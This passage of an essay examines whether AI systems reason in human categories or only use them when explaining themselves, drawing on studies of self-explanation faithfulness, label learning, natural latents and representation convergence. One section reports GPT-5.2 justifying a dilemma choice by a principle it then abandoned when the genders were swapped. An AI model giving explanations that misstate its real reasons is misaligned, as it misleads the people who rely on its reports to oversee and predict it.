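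Developers may be able to add that connection afterwards. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to describe what the model's internal features respond to. An automated judge gave these descriptions 76 points out of 100, against 40 for the original model, prompted without this training. A much larger model, trained to explain the smaller one, scored between 64 and 74. These scores measure agreement with labels from another automated method, so a description that repeats a mistake in those labels counts as correct.

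*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such results don't show introspection, because a model naturally works in its own internal format, while any other model first has to learn to translate it. This objection hardly weakens the interface view, which needs accurate reports however they are produced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports a more troubling finding. Systems can solve the standard introspection tests without access to the internals they are supposed to describe, so a good score may reflect good guessing.

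Training a model so that it has to make its predictions from the concepts it reports would connect explanation and reasoning more reliably. But those human concepts would be part of the reasoning, so the system would no longer fit the interface view. Defenders of the view who want explanations guaranteed to match the model's reasoning may have to give up some of the separation between human concepts and reasoning that made the view attractive.

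They could also ask for less. People mostly want an explanation so that they can tell what a system will do next, and it can help with that without describing the mechanism. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 language models. Each model read a short description, such as a patient's profile, made a choice between two answers and explained it. Five other models then predicted its choice in a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

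gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, though anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

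So self-explanations are useful on average, but some are badly wrong. This test would also barely detect the false explanation in the addition example. People expect a correct answer to 41 + 27 whether or not they believe the model carries digits, so the explanation doesn't change their predictions until the numbers get much longer.

### Checking the answer instead

Kambhampati's more recent work puts less weight on explanations. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that the text a model writes before answering is there to help the model, and that people should base their trust on checking the solution. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, provide some evidence that what helps a model differs from what helps a reader.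 They trained four small models on several kinds of reasoning traces, and three of the four were most accurate when trained on long traces from DeepSeek R1. But when 100 people rated how easy the traces were to follow, 25 for each kind, R1's scored lowest. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately from the traces.

This only partly supports the interface view. The participants judged how clear and consistent the text was, but couldn't tell whether it described what the model did. R1's traces are also very long, which alone may explain the low ratings. And a separately written explanation can be persuasive without being right. In another experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who couldn't check the model's answers themselves were more willing to accept them, whether or not they were correct, when shown its reasoning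 or a summary of it.

Anyone can confirm the answer 95 in a few seconds, but a triage level is hard to check when it is assigned, because nobody yet knows what will happen to the patient. The nurse's best protection against a wrong level is a reason she can compare with what she sees, provided it is the real reason for the level.

### Anticipating what people will infer

Even if its explanations are accurate, a system can't use labels well unless it anticipates what people will infer from them. When the letting agency's AI says that an applicant is "not an adult", it has to anticipate that the colleague will stop preparing the contract. An AI that calls a patient "level 2" has to anticipate that staff will take the patient straight to evaluation. Choosing what to say is a decision, so the part of the system that decides what to do seems to use the human category too.

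In their 2021 design, Kambhampati and colleagues separate the model that drives the system's decisions from a model of the person's abilities, preferences and aims, and from another of what the person expects the system to do. The model of expectations uses the person's vocabulary, because people rely on their expectations when they decide what instructions to give. The system explains itself to correct those expectations. Human categories therefore appear inside the system as information about people, and it doesn't have to use them to reason about anything else. Similarly, a historian can use the theory of the four humours to predict what a medieval physician would prescribe without using it to treat a cold.

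This reply seems good to me when people's categories don't affect the outcome. The word "urgent" doesn't affect how fast an infection spreads, but it does affect how soon the patient sees a doctor. An applicant's legal status as an adult also determines whether a court will enforce her lease. To predict the patient's wait or the court's decision, a system has to include the human category in its model of the world, because people's use of it is one of the causes. Defenders can accept this and keep the narrower claim that human categories belong in the reasoning only where people's use of them affects the outcome.

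Internal reasoning and the interface are also harder to separate in a language model than in a diagram, because the same layers of computation produce both the answer and the explanation. The Anthropic researchers found that features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active while Claude 3.5 Haiku read a case description that never used the word, so at least some human categories are present well inside the model. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the line between internal reasoning and external interface will disappear once machines have a full symbolic persona, just as philosophers have long argued that language came to shape human thought. They suggest that machines' greater capacity might keep language from constraining their thought in the same way, but leave the question open.

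## The view that speaking in human categories shapes reasoning

In 2021 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, called language an "imperfect, incomplete, and low-bandwidth serialization protocol" for thoughts. He meant that words are a poor format for sending something that already exists in a richer form. The interface view treats an AI's words similarly. Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan quote and dispute LeCun's remark in *Verbal Labels Increase Conceptual Alignment*. Even if engineers could copy a pattern of brain activity from one person to another without using words, the copy would make sense to the second person only if the two already organised their thoughts alike. Suffill and colleagues argue that sharing a language may help make people's thoughts alike.

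The corresponding claim about machines is that a system that has to speak in human categories will come to reason in them, even if its developers only meant to change how it talks. This could happen because the same network handles both speech and reasoning, because keeping two sets of categories takes extra resources, or because working with people means planning around their reactions.

### One network for talking and deciding

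A language model uses the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it transforms its input, whether it is chatting or choosing a drug dose. Suppose developers train a model to describe patients using the five triage levels. Training changes the weights so that the model writes "level 2" for the right patients. If the model forms an internal representation of "level 2" to do this, it can also use that representation in other tasks. Training changes weights a little at a time, so a network will often learn a new task sooner by using a representation it already has than by building another.

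Using the same weights for speaking and reasoning makes it possible for human categories to shape a model's reasoning, but doesn't guarantee it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying the one, yet it added 36 and 59 a different way. A large network can have separate pathways for describing a method and for doing the calculation. The argument is more convincing when the human category is useful for the decision itself, as "level 2" might be for scheduling a scan.

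### The cost of keeping two sets of categories

A system could use its own categories for decisions, people's categories for conversation, and a translation between them. Davis's factory gives an idea of how many more numbers this would require. Three categories let him describe the objects with 57 numbers instead of 128. A second set of three categories, for conversation, would require another 57, and a table linking the two sets would require 9. The total would be 123, nearly as many as in the full table that the categories were meant to replace.

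The extra numbers matter less when there are more properties. For ten properties with eight possible values each, the full table has more than a billion entries. One set of three categories takes 243 numbers, and two sets with a translation table take 495. A modern network can easily store that many, so the pressure to merge the two sets should be strongest in small systems that have to handle many human categories.

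The capacity needed to keep both sets of categories also depends on how they fit together. If a triage program sorts patients into twelve grades, and everyone in a grade gets the same human label, the program can store only the grade and look up the label. If the grades cut across the labels, it has to store both. For example, four equally common grades take 2 bits to record. Four equally common labels take another 2 bits if they are unrelated to the grades, and none if they follow from the grades. A program short of capacity could therefore save some by moving its boundaries to line up with people's. It could still make finer distinctions than its users, but its categories would be subdivisions of theirs.

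### Planning around people's reactions

As defenders of the interface view say, an AI that must predict how people will react to a label could store human categories only as information about people. But those categories can also affect which facts are worth finding out.

Suppose a triage program estimates each patient's risk of needing intensive care and assigns level 2 at 10% or above, and staff see only the level. A blood test might change one patient's estimate from 40% to 30% and another's from 11% to 8%. Only the second, smaller change affects care, because it moves the patient into a slower queue. If developers train the program to choose tests by their effect on care, it will learn to estimate risk precisely for patients near 10%, while its other estimates can be rougher. A threshold that people chose would then shape the program's own reasoning.

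This happens only to the extent that the program's estimates affect patients through the label. If doctors also see the percentages, or the program sets the oxygen flow itself, the difference between 40% and 30% may matter a great deal. Defenders of the interface view can also accept the example, because they already allow human categories into the reasoning when people's use of them affects the outcome. But they can't treat such cases as rare, because an assistant that acts only by talking to people might meet them in most of its work.

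### Made-up names for new shapes

All three arguments are about what could happen in a machine. Psychologists can test whether words affect people's thinking by teaching them new words. In *Mind Melds* (2024), Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan drew two irregular outlines and distorted each one to make a family of shapes. The two families were easy to tell apart but hard to name. In the first experiment, 84 students began with a matching task of 243 rounds. In each round, a shape appeared and vanished, and a second later the students had to pick it out from a pair that also included a shape from the other family. For 41 of the students, a voice said "a talp" or "a gek" with the first shape, depending on its family. The other 43 heard white noise. The words didn't help with the task, and both groups got about 98% right. Another 45 students skipped the matching task.

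Everyone then arranged 20 shapes on a screen, putting similar ones close together and making as many groups as they liked. To compare two people, the researchers correlated the 190 distances between shapes in one arrangement with those in the other. A score of 0 means that the arrangements had nothing in common. A second experiment used dotted, distorted circles and squares with 122 people online. The average scores were:

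| What people did before arranging the shapes | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching task with names | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Matching task with white noise | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| No matching task | 0.11 | 0.21 |

In both experiments, people who had heard the names arranged the shapes significantly more alike than either of the other groups did, although they never communicated with one another. In the first, they had also spent longer on each match than the white-noise group (692 milliseconds against 585), so the reason might be that they had looked more carefully. The second experiment largely rules this out, since the times were nearly identical. However, the researchers excluded about a third of the online participants, mostly for not arranging the shapes properly.

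Lupyan proposes that a name becomes tied to the features its examples share. A new example calls the name to mind, and the name strengthens those features, so the example seems more typical. People who all see typical talps and typical geks would then arrange them in similar ways. The first experiment fits this explanation well, because people who had heard the names kept the two families further apart, relative to the spread within each, and this accounted for the whole difference in agreement. In the second experiment, people who had heard the names didn't separate the families significantly more than the white-noise group did, but they still agreed more. So the experiments support the claim that names increase agreement more strongly than they support this explanation.

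In *Mind Melds*, names helped even when people weren't trying to coordinate, unlike in the 2019 experiment with mountain photographs. This may be because each name in *Mind Melds* went with a particular family of shapes, while the people sorting mountains chose what each name covered. Any consistent marker might work, such as a high beep for one family and a low beep for the other. Suffill and colleagues didn't test this, but Suffill, Branigan and Pickering (2016) had argued in *When the Words Don't Matter* that made-up names can work as "anchors" for forming groups, whatever their linguistic content. If any consistent marker works, human words affect people's categories because everybody shares them, and an AI and its users could get the same benefit from any other shared signal.

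The participants also heard the names but never had to use them. The experiments show that words can affect how people group things when no one asks them to speak. The view depends partly on this, but the experiments don't show that speaking has this effect.

### Whether names speed up learning

Names also sped up learning in the second experiment of Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland's 2007 study, which used friendly and unfriendly aliens. Over 144 trials with 16 aliens, 75 people decided whether to approach or escape, and a bell or a buzz signaled whether they were right. Some of them then heard or read the name "leebish" or "grecious". The names were redundant because the bell or buzz had already given people everything they needed to learn the two kinds.

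Later results are mixed. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’*, repeated the second experiment online with 76 people and found no faster learning with names. People who heard the names did best overall, and people who read them did worst, slightly below those who got no names. Kaicher calls this a partial replication because the groups differed in overall accuracy. Even that claim is doubtful, because the analysis treated each person's nine scores as if they came from nine different people, which exaggerates the evidence for differences between groups. This also makes differences in learning speed harder to detect, and each group had only 19 people, so the failure to find faster learning isn't conclusive either. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, also report a failed online replication, but the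 participants may be the same.

Mertens, Colunga and Kim (2025), in *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*, did find that names sped up learning among 41 students, in a similar task where the aliens differed in the tilt of a striped eye. Accuracy rose more steeply with names, though the groups didn't differ significantly in any single block of trials. The students also judged whether two aliens were identical. Those who had heard names noticed 80% of the differences between aliens of opposite kinds and 76% of the differences within a kind. Without names, both figures were about 79%. This pattern resembles the triage program's, which was precise near the boundary and imprecise elsewhere, although the program's would come from planning rather than from hearing names. Scott, Foley and Bozic (2025), in *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual categorisation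 and discrimination*, also report that names helped people learn new kinds of alien and tell them apart.

A model in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* may explain some of the inconsistency. In the model, a name leads learners to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning if the real category is of that kind and slows it down otherwise. In earlier work that Mertens and colleagues mention, names helped people learn categories based on the tilt of stripes but not on their spacing. If an AI learned in a similar way, human labels would improve its reasoning about some things and hinder it about others.

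### Thinking for speaking

The psycholinguist Dan Slobin made a more modest claim in *Thinking for speaking* (1987). To describe an event, a speaker has to choose features that the language makes easy to express. In English, the main verb often describes how someone moved, as in "she limped into the ward". A Spanish speaker would more naturally say that she entered, and might leave out the limp. So someone about to describe the scene in English has more reason to attend to how she walked. Slobin later called this "a special form of thought that is mobilized for communication" (quoted in Brown and Levinson, *Language as Mind Tools*, 2009). According to Treffers-Daller, the influence arises when people prepare to speak, write or translate.

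The stronger claim is associated with the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. *Imagery for speaking* (2008) explains that the Whorfian view is usually taken to be that language influences "habitual thought". If so, language should affect thinking even when nobody is about to speak. English speakers who watched the woman in silence would still tend to notice her limp, and might remember it better the next day. A test of this claim needs a task that doesn't involve words and that people can't solve by talking to themselves.

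Casasanto (2016), in *Linguistic Relativity*, reports that some of the best-studied effects of language, including the effect of colour words on colour judgements, disappear when people have to do another verbal task at the same time. In studies of how people take in events, the effect survived when the competing task didn't involve words. This suggests that the people in those studies were silently putting things into words, which would be thinking for speaking without an audience. Gleitman and Papafragou (2013), in *Relations between language and thought*, conclude that language affects how people process things in the moment but doesn't alter their concepts. *Mind Melds* can't settle whether that is right, because its participants could have been thinking "talp" and "gek" as they moved the shapes.

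There is also some evidence for the stronger claim. Brown and Levinson describe societies where people use fixed directions such as north and south, rather than left and right, both to describe where things are and to find their way. Their surroundings or way of life might explain both habits. But language could also influence how they find their way without having any special power over thought. Someone who may have to say tomorrow that the cup was north of the plate has to notice today which way north is.

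Slobin's position lies between the interface view and the view that human categories shape reasoning in general. If AI systems think for speaking, they take different things into account when they expect to have to describe something, but they can use other terms for decisions they will never describe. A program that sets the pressure in a hospital's water pipes might make mostly decisions of the second kind. Users can ask a general assistant to explain almost anything, so it would have reason to keep track of whatever they might ask about, in terms they would understand. Slobin's position and the more general view would then predict nearly the same behaviour.

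### What a test on a machine would have to show

Results about people don't apply directly to machines. People can see shapes and tell them apart before they have names for them, so researchers can compare people who learned the names with people who didn't. A language model has no comparable state without words, because it learned most of what it can do from human text. If its reasoning uses human categories, it may have learned them from that text and would have them even if it never spoke to anyone.

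The mechanism would also have to be different in a language model. In Lupyan's explanation, a name feeds back and strengthens the features that activated it. Information passes through a language model's layers in one direction while it computes a token, so the finished word can't change what happened in earlier layers. The word can affect reasoning by becoming part of the input for the next token. Developers can also change the model's weights by training it to say the word.

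Suffill and colleagues describe one result with artificial agents, from simulations by Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme (2005). Agents that named colours for one another ended up with much more similar colour categories than agents that didn't. Communication can therefore reshape a machine's categories. But Steels and Belpaeme decided how an exchange would change an agent's categories, so the result doesn't show that a language model would change in the same way.

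A direct test would use further training, such as counterfactual reflection training, to change what a model is disposed to say, then check whether its unspoken decisions also change. Suppose developers show two copies of a model the same set of containers, each with a weight and a temperature. They train one copy to describe the containers truthfully but only as "heavy" or "light", and the other to describe them truthfully but only as "warm" or "cool". Then they ask both copies how many minutes to wait before opening each container, when the right answer depends equally on weight and temperature. If speaking shapes reasoning, the first copy should give too much importance to whether a container counts as heavy, and the second to whether it counts as warm.

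The copies would have to answer with a number alone, since any working they wrote out could bring the words back in as input. The right answer must not depend on how people use the words, because the interface view allows human categories into the reasoning in that case. A third copy, trained on the same containers with randomly assigned words, would play the part of the white-noise group. It would show how much any extra training disturbs the answers. The developers could also tell the copies, in half of the trials, that they would have to describe the container afterwards. The three positions make different predictions:

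| Position | Decisions the model expects to describe | Decisions it will never describe |
|---|---|---|
| Human categories stay at the interface | No change | No change |
| Thinking for speaking | Change | No change |
| Speaking shapes reasoning in general | Change | Change |

If nothing changed, the view could still be right about words that a model has used throughout its training. A few hours of extra training might alter only the last steps before the model produces output, while years of human text could have shaped all the earlier steps.

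## The view that good categories converge, so the gap is small

On the convergence view, an AI left to form its own categories would mostly sort the world as people do, so engineers would have little need to keep human labels apart from its reasoning. If the world has clusters, like the one that bananas form, any capable learner should find them, because they make prediction easier. An AI would then already have something close to "banana" and would only have to learn the word for it.

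In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to some everyday support for this view. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise. But Wentworth and Lorell also take seriously the possibility that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. They ask when one learner can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's.

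### Two conditions that guarantee translation

A latent variable is something unobserved that a model uses to explain its observations. Suppose Alice and Bob watch 1,000 tosses of a bent coin. Alice's latent variable is the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads. Bob may use a different one. They divide the tosses into the first 500, X₁, and the last 500, X₂, and agree on the probability of every possible result.

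Alice's latent variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that Λ accounts for everything that connects the two halves:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either half is enough to work out Λ. This usually holds only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how much uncertainty about Λ remains after seeing one half.

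The coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, either set of 500 tosses will usually give an estimate within four percentage points of that. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the last 500 tosses from the first 500. Wentworth and Lorell make the point with a die.

By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent also has to satisfy mediation, so it must contain any information that the two halves share. Alice can work out the bias from either half, so the halves share that information and Bob's latent must contain it. He might store it as odds of 7 to 3 where she has 70%, but she can convert one into the other.

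Alice's concept has to be recoverable from each half of the tosses because Bob might have kept only that half. Suppose her latent is the bias together with the result of the first toss. This still satisfies mediation. But Bob could use the last 500 tosses as his latent, since they trivially account for whatever connects the halves, and he couldn't work out from them how the first toss landed.

Human labels are often much coarser than a coin's exact bias. In another example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. Their theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about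 which side won. "Mostly heads" isn't a natural latent, because it covers coins with a bias of 51% and of 99%, and so leaves much of the connection between the batches unexplained. It can still be worked out from the bias, though the bias can't be worked out from it, and an AI needs only the first of these to talk to people. If people can read a label off either part of the evidence, an AI that fully explains how the parts are connected can work out the label, even if the label alone explains much less.

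Davis's objects with forty measurements also fit this theory. An object's kind satisfies mediation, and any twenty of its measurements identify the kind correctly about 97% of the time. An AI that had never heard of A and B would still have good reason to form those two kinds.

### What the theorem leaves open

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each of the two observations fully determines some fact, and the observations are independent given that fact. The temperature of a gas comes close, because a small region on either side of the container is enough to estimate it, and the two regions are otherwise nearly independent. Whether "urgent" or "mature" comes close is an empirical question.

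The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations in question. An AI that predicts patients' outcomes better than the nurses do doesn't meet this condition for those outcomes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its categories will match theirs. Even where a translation exists, Wentworth and Lorell say the agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. They also argue only informally that different minds would settle on natural latents at all, on the grounds that a system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel would tend to keep just the information the two share.

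*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's internal representation of a text is approximately a weighted sum of terms that each reflect how probable a human-interpretable concept is, given that text. The proof assumes that such concepts generated the text and that the text nearly determines which ones apply. The result therefore supports the idea that a model can recover human concepts from human writing, but it can't show that a learner would arrive at them by studying the world.

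### Whether neural networks become more alike

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even when one network processes text and another processes images. Huh and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

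Gröger and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, and so can models with more layers to choose the best match from. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance scores by shuffling the data and corrected for them. After the correction, overall similarity largely stopped growing with model size, but agreement about near neighbours remained. For example, two large models might both place "robin" next to "sparrow" and "wren" without agreeing on how far apart the three are or how far birds are from bats.

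Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove the overall trend, so global convergence remains an open question. The finding about neighbours is more secure and supports the convergence view, but it is not enough to establish it, because learners who agree on which things are most alike can still disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. These comparisons are also between models, which could come to resemble one another without resembling people.

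### Sorting objects as people do

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared two models with people. Each model was given three of 1,854 everyday objects at a time and picked the odd one out, about 4.7 million times. ChatGPT-3.5 read the objects' names and descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. The researchers already had a similar number of judgements from 12,340 people. From each set of answers, they derived 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", and gave every object a score on each dimension so that the scores predicted the answers.

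Of these 66 dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a fairly low threshold, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variation. The match looks better for broad categories. Du and colleagues took 1,112 objects from 18 categories and assigned each to the category with the nearest average scores. This was right 83.4% of the time with ChatGPT's dimensions, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with people's, while guessing would be right about 10% of the time. ChatGPT's dimensions came from dictionary-style descriptions, which often say what kind of thing an object is, but Gemini's came close using only pictures.

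The differences were systematic. People had dimensions for red, white and black, and neither model did, although Gemini's input included colour. In one case, people chose the odd one out based on redness, while ChatGPT chose based on whether the objects were protective. The models also made some finer distinctions than people did, such as having separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, or for frozen treats and hot drinks.

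Both models are now old. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models, up to GPT-4.1, with 20 people who rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. Larger models were closer to people, but size explained only about 16% of the variation in similarity, and similarity improved more on some dimensions than on others.

### Broad categories and typical members

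Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had also rated how typical each item was (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance). They took the lists of numbers that more than 40 models use to represent these words, grouped them into clusters with a standard algorithm, and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers.

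Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, was competitive. This suggests that broad categories are easy to find in text, as the convergence view predicts, but not that more capable learners get steadily closer to human categories.

The models did much worse on typicality. If a model represented birds as people do, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated the categories best matched these ratings less well than the models' input layer did.

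Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do, and lose nuance in doing so. This conclusion is less convincing, because their score penalises categories whose members are spread out in the model's own representation, and the clustering algorithm works by minimising that spread. Human categories were therefore likely to score worse, whatever their merits.

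Measuring typicality from internal numbers may also understate what a model can do. Du and colleagues found that similarities based on the choices of Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text, correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for similarities based on its internal image features. For Llama 3.1, though, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.49. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models directly how likely a member of a category is to have some feature. Their answers correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85, depending on the model. This makes it less likely that models generally miss the internal structure of categories, though it doesn't replicate Shani and colleagues' test, because how common a feature is and how typical a member is are different questions.

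Models may even favor typical members of a category too strongly. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of various categories and compared their answers with older records of what people say first. At least one person had given the same answer as the model 92% of the time. But 95% of the models named oak when asked for a tree, compared with 31% of people. "Orange" made up 14% of people's answers for a fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The comparison is loose because a set of models isn't a population in the way a group of people is. Still, an AI that assumes "tree" means an oak will misunderstand some of what people tell it.

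Agreement between models and people also depends on the category. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), their judgements of emotion in text correlated at 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, but at 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. Agreement tended to be higher where the wording clearly signals the emotion, as "thank you" does for gratitude.

### Convergence or copying

Nearly all of this evidence is weakened by the fact that the models learned from human text. A model's categories could resemble ours because both reflect the world, or because the model picked ours up from our writing. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models' concepts approach a shared structure that predicts human judgements well, but those models also learned from human text.

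Vision models offer a partial check, because they can learn from images with less help from language. *Human alignment of neural network representations* gave such models the same odd-one-out task and found that the training data and objective affected how closely they matched people, while size and architecture had essentially no effect. So a system's training data and objective may matter more than how capable it is.

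There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes research that treats a language's words as a compressed code, which should be simple but still let a listener recover what the speaker meant. When researchers apply this to colour words, they account for how well human eyes can tell colours apart. An AI with an infrared camera would face the same trade-off with different inputs, so its most efficient colour categories could differ from ours.

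For someone who only wants an AI to understand "bird", it doesn't matter whether the AI copied the category from human text or arrived at it by learning about the world. The difference matters for predicting whether other systems will have the same categories. Categories that reflect the structure of the world should appear in any capable system, including one that learns mostly from sensors or from its own trial and error, while categories copied from human text may be missing from a system that learned from something else.

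### Categories that follow payoffs

The main objection to the convergence view is that many of the labels people most need to share, such as legal adulthood or a job title, were never meant to follow clusters of similar individuals. A learner looking only at the individuals would have no reason to draw the line where people do.

O'Connor (2016), in *Games and Kinds*, makes a general version of this argument using similarity-maximising games, which extend Lewis's signalling game to states that can be more or less alike. Players in these games also earn something for coming close, so they have a reason to use one signal for similar states (*The Evolution of Vagueness*, 2013). O'Connor argues that the resulting words can still fail to track natural clusters in two ways.

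Words can group similar things together and still be conventional. Suppose twelve colours form an evenly spaced ring and speakers have two words for them. They can divide the ring in half in six ways, all of which group similar colours equally well. Two communities could therefore each have an excellent system and disagree about many of the colours.

The other, which O'Connor considers more important, is that words exist to help people act successfully. If success depends on something other than the clusters, words will divide things according to what brings success. In an invented example, a depot handles 80 parcels a day. Forty weigh under 2 kg, and the rest are spread evenly between 8 and 16 kg. The conveyor belt can carry up to 12 kg, and anything heavier needs a trolley. If workers call out "light" and "heavy" according to the two clusters, they can send all the light parcels to the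 belt, but half of the heavy ones belong there too. Whether they send the heavy parcels to the belt or the trolley, they handle only 60 parcels correctly. If the words instead divide the parcels at 12 kg, in the middle of the heavier cluster, the workers handle all 80 correctly.

The position of the boundary also matters more when it cuts through a cluster. If one worker divides light from heavy at 4 kg and another at 6 kg, they never disagree, because no parcel weighs between 4 and 6 kg. If one puts the trolley limit at 12 kg and the other at 14 kg, they disagree about ten parcels a day. The evidence for convergence mostly shows rough matches between learners, which are enough for natural categories but not for categories like legal adulthood, where there are as many people just below the line as just above it.

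A defender could reply that the belt is part of the world too, and that a learner who knew about it would draw the line at 12 kg. O'Connor notes that people who think natural kinds are clusters of properties can fall back on "promiscuous realism", the view that the world contains many equally real groupings and our purposes determine which ones we use. That view may preserve the claim that the categories are real, but it doesn't support convergence, because an AI with different purposes or a different body could use other groupings that are just as real.

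Davis's forty-first measurement is an even harder case for the convergence view. If two partners label objects by that measurement alone, an AI that understands the real kinds perfectly still can't reliably predict which label they will use. It has to look at the measurement and know that its partners use it.

### Learning a convention as a fact about people

The best reply is that conventions are also facts, which an AI can learn by observing people. It can learn where adulthood begins from statutes, contracts and court decisions, even though nothing about a seventeen-year-old's brain marks the boundary.

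The idea of a natural latent makes this reply more precise. In a country where citizens can vote and sign binding contracts from eighteen, we can infer whether a citizen is legally an adult from how either a polling station or a court would treat them. Once we know that, we learn little more about how one would treat them from how the other does. Legal adulthood is therefore close to a natural latent over how institutions behave, though it is a poor summary of how teenagers develop. People created this cluster by adopting the convention, and a system that has to predict what institutions will do would benefit from learning it.

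A language model can learn old and widespread conventions well because people have written about them at length, so the gap between its categories and ours may be small even for "adult". But this is a considerable change to the convergence view. The original claim was that any capable learner would arrive at our categories because the world has clusters. The revised claim is that a learner would pick them up from our use of them, given enough data about us. An AI that learned medicine only from scans and blood tests might discover diabetes, but it would never discover triage level 2, which is a convention.

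Local and recent conventions are also hard to learn from data. When the short-staffed hospital moves mild chest pain from level 2 to level 3, a system relying on last year's records will give the wrong level unless somebody tells it about the change. A system may also know a convention without following it. The letting agency's AI could predict perfectly how a court would classify the seventeen-year-old and still call her an adult, if its developers had trained it to base its answer on its own estimate of her maturity.

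## The view that the shared vocabulary should change

Coordination requires a code that both sides share, as in Lewis's lantern game, but the code can be new. People add words to their languages when enough of them need a name for something, as they did with "doomscrolling". If an AI has useful categories that no existing word fits, people could learn new words for them. They could also coin words for human ideas that machines keep getting wrong.

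Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for doing both. They assume that people and machines form different concepts, so they treat understanding an AI and controlling it as two sides of one communication problem. They don't expect larger models to close the gap, because a system that surpasses people will have concepts that people lack.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a speaker with enough time can describe almost anything in existing words, but they point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", and nobody could then form "houseboat". Suppose a triage program finds a group of patients who look stable on arrival and often get worse within six hours. A nurse can say all of that once, but in a handover about fifteen patients she needs a word. Few groupings deserve their own word. A word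 for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be used, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little.

An old word can also mislead. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from ours. If the triage program called its new group "unstable", nurses would expect those patients to have low blood pressure, as unstable patients often do. A made-up label would avoid that expectation, but people would have to learn what it meant before they could use it.

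### Adding a word to a language model

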